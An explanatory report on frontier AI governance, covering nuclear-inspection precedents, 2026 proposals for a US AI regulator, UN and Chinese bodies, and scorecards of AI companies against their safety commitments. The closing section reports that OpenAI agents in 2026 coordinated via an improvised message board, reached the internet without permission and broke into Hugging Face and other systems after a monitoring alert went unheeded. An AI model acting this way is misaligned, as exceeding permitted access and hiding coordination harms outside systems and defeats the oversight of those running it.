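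China could make the same objection to an AI plan that lets the United States keep its best models while everyone else submits to inspection. Two rivals can avoid the question of who goes first by acting simultaneously, for instance by opening equal numbers of data centers to inspectors on the same day. The leader would still be ahead, though, and a country that thinks the lead will decide everything may not accept that.

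### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and then announced that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium program and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. When the deal collapsed eight years later, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council did not order broad sanctions until after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

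The inspectors did their job in 1992, but other governments failed to respond in time. The founders of an AI body should therefore agree on the response to a breach before one happens. They could, for example, require chip suppliers to stop deliveries on the day a state refuses an inspection, and to resume them only if the members vote to allow it. Under a similar rule in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025 to restore the sanctions, over Russian and Chinese objections. Stopping chip deliveries would be less effective against a country that makes its own chips.

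### Three American regulators

Recent plans start with a national regulator instead of a world authority. Between 2 June and 14 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis each proposed one for the United States:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | FAA | A stronger version of an existing government testing center | FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers |
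| Who decides on release | The government, using outside assessments | The developer | The developer at first; later a model would have to pass the body's tests |
| What triggers review | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, by a company with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The planned release of one of the most capable models | Scores on a set of benchmarks that the body keeps updating |
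| Who pays | Developers engage evaluators; governments and industry make sure evaluators have funds | Congress pays for the center; developers hire their own auditors | Mostly the industry |
| Route to international reach | A coalition of democracies that controls the supply of chips | A US-led forum and the network of national AI institutes | Access to the American market, then shared standards |

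Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The risks covered would be biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that worsens the other three. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the company's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

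OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Developers would have to let CAISI evaluate their most capable models before release, then publish CAISI's findings and their own response. But CAISI could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. In 2023, OpenAI had wanted an international agency with much more power.

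In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that developers voluntarily submit models to a new standards body up to 30 days before release. The review would become compulsory once it had proved reliable. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. Most of its board members would be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

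The trigger for review affects which companies can avoid it. Benchmarks would identify a capable model that was trained efficiently enough to stay under a fixed compute threshold. Hassabis expected the "frontier" label to carry prestige, which would give companies a reason to score well. That may be true while the review is voluntary, but a company that could lose a product launch because of the review would have a reason to score just below the benchmark threshold.

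All three plans concentrate on release, which leaves a gap in the oversight of internal use. OpenAI partly covered this with regular outside assessments of powerful internal models, but nobody could stop the company from using those models. Amodei's November outline would go further by letting the government block training and internal use.

### The critique of OpenAI's plan

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined OpenAI's plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan's main objection was that an evaluator can't really act as a gate without the power to withhold permission. Publishing the evaluator's findings would put pressure on a developer, and OpenAI also wanted companies to remain liable for severe harm. Khan thought publicity and liability could work for most risks but not for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit can't undo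 one.

The deadline makes the problem worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that CAISI can evaluate two models at a time and that each evaluation takes the full 30 days the law allows. It could handle 24 models a year if they arrived at regular intervals, but if five companies each submitted one in the same week, three could go on sale unevaluated. Khan suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead. A draft bill in the House implied a budget of about $100 million a year. Khan expected experts to be the scarcest resource, since AI companies can pay them more.

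Khan also objected that Congress could remove working state laws on frontier safety before the federal system could function. OpenAI wanted federal law to replace those state laws, which Congress could do with one vote. But CAISI's tests for loss of control and recursive self-improvement don't exist yet and could take years to develop.

The plan leaves "severe risk" undefined and would have CAISI develop measures of recursive self-improvement with the companies it measures. Those who define the measures decide what counts as dangerous, so Khan wanted the public body to make the final decision on them. Khan also questioned the need for a new industry of certified private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers, which government staff could assess directly, perhaps sooner and with more independence.

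Khan acknowledged that OpenAI's design has an advantage because no single official could censor a product. OpenAI could keep most of this advantage by letting CAISI delay a release only for a short, fixed period and requiring court approval for any longer delay.

### Who pays the regulator

Hassabis wanted the industry to provide most of the money because testing needs expensive experts and a lot of computing power. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compared this arrangement to the one at credit rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated paid them. An independent majority on the board would help, but members' interests can change.

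One proposal divides the work among three groups. Neutral funders would pay for writing the standards, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organizations would carry out the evaluations. Companies would commit both their money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, in a single multi-year agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

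In July, the Trump administration considered creating a body like FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* later reported that a draft order to create one had stalled. The White House accord that followed in September left the companies to police themselves, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

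### How an American body could reach other countries

Aviation offers a precedent for extending national rules abroad. The FAA checks whether other governments supervise their airlines properly, and airlines from countries that fail can't add new flights to the United States. The oversight body Hassabis proposes could also use access to the American market as leverage, because foreign developers would need its approval to sell frontier models there.

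A ban on sales would work on companies that want American customers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why China would heed an American standards body. A ban also has little effect on a model whose weights anyone can download.

Altman and Amodei would offer rewards as well. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) quotes Altman's proposal for a US-led forum that sets standards, analyzes risks impartially and gives the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's plan, Amodei wanted democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. He hoped the benefits would eventually draw in the whole world, with each country keeping authority over its own affairs.

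Such a club could spread common tests among allies fairly quickly. But it is a poor basis for inspecting China, because a country under an embargo has little reason to open its laboratories to the countries enforcing it. Nguyen and colleagues doubted that even American allies would accept a body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards, and suggested giving allied governments seats from the start.

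### What exists at the end of 2026

No international body can inspect a frontier developer anywhere in the world or order one to stop. The closest thing to a multinational regulator is the European Commission. The EU's AI Act provides for it to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU's 27 countries and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. Other international bodies have far weaker powers:

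| Body | Members | What it can do | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish yearly reports and shorter briefs | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and other participants | Discuss AI governance | The same |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding in 2024 | Run joint tests and share methods | Each government pays for its own institute |
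| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding countries, led by China | Organize cooperation and training | No budget in the reported terms |

The UN General Assembly established the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* quotes the resolution's instruction to support both "within existing resources". When a journalist pointed out at a UN press conference that there were no resources, Secretary-General António Guterres replied that he expected to find funding.

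The panel works much faster than the IPCC. It released a preliminary report in July 2026, days before the first dialogue in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the brief's conclusion that stopping one incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents. The panel also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, which would bring it closer to the Security Council's work.

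Because the briefs are produced faster, they get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. The panel's independence is also in dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that four of the 40 experts hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel can also do little without the main AI powers. AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* argues that the UN can't enforce its resolutions and that they would be ineffective if the United States or China pulled out.

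The national institutes have more technical skill. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI have both tested unreleased frontier models, but only because developers let them. China is not a member of the institutes' network. OpenAI suggested that the network could eventually help governments check whether others were keeping to agreed safeguards. To do that, the network would need China as a member and a legal right of access.

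China has its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which representatives of 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them, with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). A council makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). The agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), but its reported terms include no inspections or limits on developers.

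### The danger of concentrated power

A regulator with access to every frontier model would be a tempting target for spies, as Nguyen and colleagues warned. Whoever controlled the regulator could also use it to favor some companies, punish others or take the most powerful models for the government.

The American government can already restrict AI models without a regulator. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Axios reported that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". The government then wrote a secret framework for reviewing models. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen it while open-source developers were mostly left out. Oversight might therefore be less arbitrary with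 a regulator that publishes its rules than with no regulator.

Amodei worried that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, so Anthropic's plan would allow a model to be blocked only for the four listed risks and calls for protection against political favoritism. A law could also require written reasons for blocking a model and allow appeals. These safeguards take time, which is a drawback if a model is about to do serious harm. One compromise is an emergency order that takes effect immediately but expires after, say, 30 days unless a court confirms it.

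An international body that only inspects and reports has fairly little power to abuse. A joint laboratory with a monopoly on superintelligence would be far more dangerous, because no rival could restrain whoever took it over. The Baruch Plan would have given one authority both control of nuclear technology and the power to punish violators. Founders of an AI body would do better to separate control of the technology from the power to punish, even if this makes the body slower to act.

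### The danger of leaving out poorer states

At WAICO's launch, Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies must not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Including every nation is practical as well as fair, because a country that gets nothing from an agreement has little reason to turn away a developer who wants to build a data center beyond the inspectors' reach.

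Under Altman's and Amodei's plans, poorer countries could get access to AI by following rules that richer countries largely wrote. China has offered them founding membership of an organization. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that China has also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. That is only 1,000 a year, but the United States has not made a comparable offer through a body of its own.

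More members could make decisions slower and secrets harder to keep. The IAEA's board is a useful compromise. It reserves 13 of its 35 seats mainly for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 by region. An AI body could reserve seats for the countries with the most computing power and let only a small inspection staff see companies' secrets.

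Poorer countries may not stay in an AI agreement if all they get is seats on the oversight body. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Many of them complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the deal, and the IAEA still relies on voluntary contributions for much of its technical help. An AI agreement could instead require the richest members to pay a fixed amount each year toward AI access and training for poorer members, starting on the day inspections begin.

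## Scoring companies against their commitments

Few public bodies can yet make frontier developers disclose what they are doing, so outsiders mostly judge them against their own promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including nine of the White House signatories, made another set at a summit in Seoul. Several groups have since graded the companies, and the grades depend heavily on how each group turned the commitments' loose wording into tests.

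### Turning a promise into a test

An assessor starts by copying down the exact words, who said them and when, because a paraphrase easily makes a promise sound firmer than it was. Next comes the question of whether the statement is a promise at all. Companies mix commitments with forecasts and with advice to others, and only a commitment can be kept or broken. Earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic include all of these:

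| Statement | Kind | What an assessor can ask |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is about to build AGI, and start assisting it (2018) | Commitment with a condition | Did the condition arise, and what did OpenAI do? |
| It is important that efforts like OpenAI's submit to independent audits before release (2023) | Opinion about what developers should do | Did OpenAI follow its own advice? |
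| AI could exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years (2023) | Prediction | Was it right? (This has no bearing on whether OpenAI kept its word.) |
| Major governments could set up a joint project (2023) | Suggestion to others | Did OpenAI later support or oppose the idea? |
| Anthropic expects to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably do so (2026) | Statement of intent | Has Anthropic changed its mind, and did it say so? |

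The assessor then writes down what evidence would show that the company kept the promise and what evidence would show a breach. Doing this before looking at any company's record makes it harder to give a favorite an easier test. The assessor also needs the verdicts "not yet triggered", for a promise whose condition hasn't arisen, and "unknown".

Companies also change their promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. An assessor should judge conduct against the version in force at the time, and separately record each change and whether it strengthened or weakened the promise. A company that weakens a promise just before it would have to act on it hasn't broken the promise, but the change still leaves anyone who relied on it worse off.

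### A worked example

The White House commitments leave a lot for an assessor to interpret. In one sentence, for example, the companies promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" program of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do), "drawing on independent domain experts" and covering "all major public releases of new models within scope".

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope of the commitments changed within two months. The first seven companies signed in July 2023, when the commitments covered models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then available. When eight more signed in September, the commitments applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

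A company whose best model is weaker than GPT-4 could release a better one, still weaker than GPT-4, without letting any outsider test it. That would comply with the July text but break the September one.

The other phrases need definitions too. These are possible choices, and a different assessor could reasonably make others:

| Phrase | What it leaves open | A test the assessor could adopt |
|---|---|---|
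| "major public releases" | How big a release has to be | Any model the company announces under a new name or version number |
| "within scope" | The July or the September definition | The text that the company signed |
| "independent" | Whether testers may take the company's money | No job or shares at the company, and public disclosure of any fee |
| "drawing on" | How much the experts have to do | Written findings from at least one expert before release |

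The assessor can list every major release since the company signed and look for dated evidence that outsiders tested each one beforehand, such as a report that names the testers and the risks they examined. A tester's statement that access came only after release would count against the company. The promise doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, so an untested internal model would not be a breach. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

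Wang and colleagues used a simpler test that split the red-teaming commitment into three yes-or-no questions. For questions about a specific model, they looked only at each company's flagship. Eight of the 16 companies met the criterion for external red-teaming, seven met the one for internal red-teaming, and two met the one for covering all the listed risks. Because the commitment covers every major release, a pass on the flagship is only partial evidence that a company kept it.

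Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI received a pass for external testing but a fail for internal testing. The three probably published too little about their own tests, since it would be odd for a company to invite outsiders to attack its model without ever trying this itself.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 questions and answered each for 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average company passed on 53 percent of the questions. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had signed a year after the first companies.

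| Commitment | Average score | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Red-team models | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 0 |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |

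(Wang and colleagues give two figures for model weights. The difference is whether Palantir gets zero or full marks.)

The ranking at the top is fragile. OpenAI passed on 25 questions, Anthropic on 24, Google on 23 and Microsoft on 22, so each is one judgment ahead of the next. Microsoft would overtake Google if the scoring gave equal weight to each commitment instead of each question.

Two authors scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480. Two people who each passed 53 percent of the pairs at random would agree about half the time, so the authors' 76 percent agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team then settled the other 117 cases by discussion. Disagreement on that scale could easily change the order of the top four companies, but it could hardly close the gap between OpenAI's 25 passes and Apple's four.

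A zero means that the study found too little public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the commitment to mark such content, which is partly why its average score is so high. The average among the eight companies that do make them was 84 percent.

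An assessor can avoid treating silence as failure by reporting it separately. Suppose a company has documented that it kept 12 of 30 promises, has visibly broken 3 and has published nothing useful about the other 15. Its score on a yes-or-no scale would be 40 percent, but it may have kept anywhere from 40 to 90 percent of its promises. Even the lower figure assumes its documents are accurate.

Some companies had already argued that they met their commitments. Meta claimed that it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues credited this as public reporting instead, because they thought that sharing information with other companies had to go beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but didn't specify that they covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point. They praised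 Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments. MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven signatories for their own accounts in 2024, and all but Inflection replied.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership may have helped, or large companies with safety teams may be more likely to join. The study cannot show that signing changed the companies' behavior, because nobody scored them beforehand. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments require a public report, perhaps after six months, on what each company did and whether those actions were new.

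### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Assessors can easily check whether a company published a framework by then.

Even so, the trackers give different impressions. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found just after the deadline that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not kept every part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 20 signatories, four of which joined later, and lists 12 companies with published policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax,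 Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, have published related material but not a full framework.

The Midas Project's tracker lists Meta and xAI as failures, while METR's lists them as having published policies. The Midas Project asked whether a company had done everything it promised. METR recorded whether a policy existed and warned that listing one was not an endorsement. Readers who want to know whether companies kept their word need the Midas Project's stricter test, but METR's is much harder to dispute.

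The companies also promised to follow their frameworks, which is harder than publishing them. To judge whether a company did so, an assessor would have to know what risks it found before it developed or released a model, and what level of risk it considered acceptable. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post written when the companies signed, complained that people discussed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans contained or whether companies followed them.

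### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes the broadest assessment, the *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The top grade is worth 4.3 points, and a company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

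| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | Signed and published a framework |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Signed and published a framework |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Signed and published a framework |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F | Signed and published a framework |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D− | 0.88 | D− | F | Signed, no framework |
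| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | Signed and published a framework |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | Signed, no framework |

The companies were weakest on existential safety, meaning a credible plan for controlling AI that could match or exceed people. Reviewers found that even the three leaders lacked an explicit strategy and scored above the others only because of their research and support for outside researchers. In risk assessment, no company had run experiments on how much its current flagship model could help people cause harm, and almost none had its safety tests independently reviewed. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and that testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely.

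The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

Small changes in grade deserve caution. OpenAI fell from its December 2025 grade of C+, but its score was only 0.02 short of another C+, and the Institute gives its new grade as C+ in one passage. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the earlier edition, which covered eight companies. The Institute has since added Mistral to the companies it grades, along with a new reviewer and indicators on safety incidents and military use. These changes to the assessment may account for part of any change in grade.

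Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the seven reviewers disagreed. They did differ over companies that had published nothing about whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. An earlier study, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI safety policies*, was more open on this point. In it, 15 researchers scored companies from 0 to 2 on 42 practices, using a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own scores.

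The Institute also surveys companies directly, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered its 2026 survey. OpenAI disclosed in its reply that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. xAI didn't answer, for the first time since the index began, and its grade fell from a D to an F. Reviewers had other complaints about xAI, so it is hard to know how much its silence affected the grade.

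For some indicators, reviewers went beyond company documents and considered lawsuits over deaths, the models' results on safety tests, and how companies treated employees who raised concerns. They thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticizing Meta. However, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about most of their internal practices and has to assume that their official reports are true.

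The Institute assesses companies but also campaigns, and two of its indicators reflect this: whether a company answered the survey, and whether it endorsed the Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the Institute. The effect was probably small, since Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader to sign the call and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing.

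### Where the assessments agree and clash

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in both the White House study and the index. Meta comes last of the four in both, but OpenAI leads in the study and Anthropic leads in the index. The grades also look very different, since OpenAI passed 83 percent of the study's questions but got a C in the index.

Wang and colleagues measured a company against its own promises, while the Institute's reviewers measured it against what they thought safety required. These results are compatible because a company can do most of what it promised and still do less than the reviewers thought necessary.

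Wang and colleagues and the Institute both found outside scrutiny weak, whether through rewards for reporting flaws or independent reviews of safety tests. Of the two, only Wang and colleagues graded the security of model weights, and they gave most companies zero. The Institute decided that companies disclose too little to grade their investment in protecting weights. It confirms that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework almost 16 months after the Seoul deadline.

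The Institute also records how far companies have implemented their frameworks. It describes Meta's as substantially implemented and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as still in progress. But reviewers gave Meta's framework the lowest grade of the three, and a weaker framework may be easier to implement fully.

### Vaguer promises

Scoring companies against their own commitments gives them a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. In the White House study, at least ten companies passed the item on "protecting children" because the study gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Only one or two companies passed the much more specific item on having a program to detect insider threats.

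Vague wording doesn't guarantee a company a lenient test, though. Only Google and Inflection passed on "empowering trust and safety teams", because Wang and colleagues required evidence that a company had such a team and gave it resources or authority. Companies can always dispute a strict test of a vague promise.

The Institute's reviewers complained that safety frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds, which leaves outsiders little to check. Nobody has shown that companies avoid numbers because of the scorecards; they may be uncertain where danger begins, or want the freedom to change their plans. An assessor can reduce the incentive to make vague promises by grading separately how precise and demanding a promise is and whether the company kept it. A company that replaced a firm promise with a loose one would then get a lower grade for the promise itself, even if it kept the new one.

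Giving credit for signing creates a similar problem. In the index, companies without a safety framework could still gain a little credit for signing safety commitments. A company that signs and then does nothing should score no higher than one that never signed, and arguably lower, because it got good publicity for signing.

### Scoring the 2026 accord

No scored assessment of the White House accord of September 2026 seems to have appeared by early December. Its reported terms don't require companies to publish what they have done, so an assessor would face the same lack of disclosure as Wang and colleagues did. The terms are also the same for the chipmaker Nvidia as for companies that mainly build models, although Wang and colleagues advised tailoring commitments to each company's role.

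Parts of it would still make good tests. An assessor could ask each company who its outside auditor is, when the auditor started, who pays for the audit and which directors sit on the board's oversight committee. An assessor without access to the company would find it much harder to judge whether internal controls "work".

The summer index also includes a record from before the companies signed, which the 2023 study lacked. In June, reviewers found almost no independent review of companies' safety tests. If most signatories have their tests independently reviewed by mid-2027, the accord may deserve some of the credit, though new laws could have had the same effect. Illinois, for example, has passed a law requiring independent audits.

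## Comparing developers' conduct with their proposals

A score shows how far a company kept its promises, but not why it kept some and gave up others. Dates help by showing what the company had promised before it acted and what it announced before it changed course. A promise counts as changed openly if the company announced the change itself, and as dropped if the company stopped acting on it without saying so. Opinions cannot be tested, and neither can promises too vague to check against evidence.

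### OpenAI

| Statement | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023: efforts like OpenAI's should submit to independent audits before release | Outsiders tested many models, but nobody audited the company regularly | Partly kept |
| February 2023: leading developers may need to agree to limit growth in compute | No agreement exists | Untestable |
| February 2023: decisions about models will require unusual caution | Executives hurried tests despite warnings; OpenAI later paused training | Partly kept |
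| May 2023: superintelligence needs an authority with power to inspect and restrict | OpenAI opposed a strict state bill, then backed mandatory but weaker federal rules | Changed openly |
| July 2023: a fifth of its compute for controlling superintelligence | The team got far less, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year | Dropped |
| September 2026: no public share offering in 2026 | None by early December | Kept so far |

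In 2023, OpenAI promised to say more about independent audits later that year. It did so in December, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which provided for qualified outsiders to audit its test results. The April 2025 version is weaker. Under it, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available.

METR and others have tested OpenAI's models, but a test only shows what a model can do. An auditor would also check whether the company had followed its own procedures. In June 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index found almost no independent review of any company's safety tests. That September, Lehane endorsed two California bills that would set standards for independent AI assessors and auditors.

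OpenAI suggested an agreement to slow the growth of compute, but it did not commit to slowing its own growth without one. No such agreement exists, so OpenAI did not break a promise when it chose not to slow down by itself.

### The pledge of a fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to learn how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never got close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

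Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew, summarizing a later New Yorker investigation, reported that the team got 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to count the 20 percent. It makes a large difference:

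| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year, as a share of July 2023 compute | Was 1 to 2 percent too little? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20% | Yes, by a wide margin |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | Yes |
| 20% in total, mostly in the fourth year | 1% or 2% | No; a breach would be certain only in July 2027 |

OpenAI could have kept its pledge only under the last reading, and that reading is hard to reconcile with disbanding the team in the first year. OpenAI could reply that other staff continued the research, but an assessor would need to know how much compute they used before accepting that reply.

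The pledge should also have become easier to keep as OpenAI's compute grew, because it covered only a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. If the total doubled every year (an illustrative rate), the promised amount would equal 10 percent of the total after one year and 2.5 percent after three. If the reported 1 to 2 percent refers to OpenAI's later total, the same growth means the team would have received slightly more, but still at most about 4 percent of the original base, compared with the promised 20 percent.

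Kahn's sources had a good reason to stay anonymous, although anonymity normally weakens a story. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back the vested shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". But while the clause was in force, former employees' silence was poor evidence that the company was keeping its promises.

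### OpenAI's lobbying

A month after OpenAI's founders proposed an international authority for superintelligence, Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied the European Union to loosen its AI Act. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

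In 2025, Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donation isn't strictly part of OpenAI's record. Still, Lehane now lists the RAISE Act among the laws the company has supported.

In 2023, OpenAI favored a powerful authority that no government was about to create, while it resisted weaker rules that legislators might pass. Its federal plan of June 2026 would give the government's testing center no power to hold back a model. This pattern is troubling, even though a company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad, and OpenAI's preference for national rules is respectable.

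OpenAI's position shifted in September 2026, when Lehane called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, admitting that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four bills, so the endorsement came too late to help them pass, but it may have made a veto less likely.

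### The warnings before the 2026 incidents

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures.

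OpenAI's own account adds later warnings, which Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, sets out:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board, and some reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of activity; on-call staff decided not to stop the test |
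| July | The agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems |
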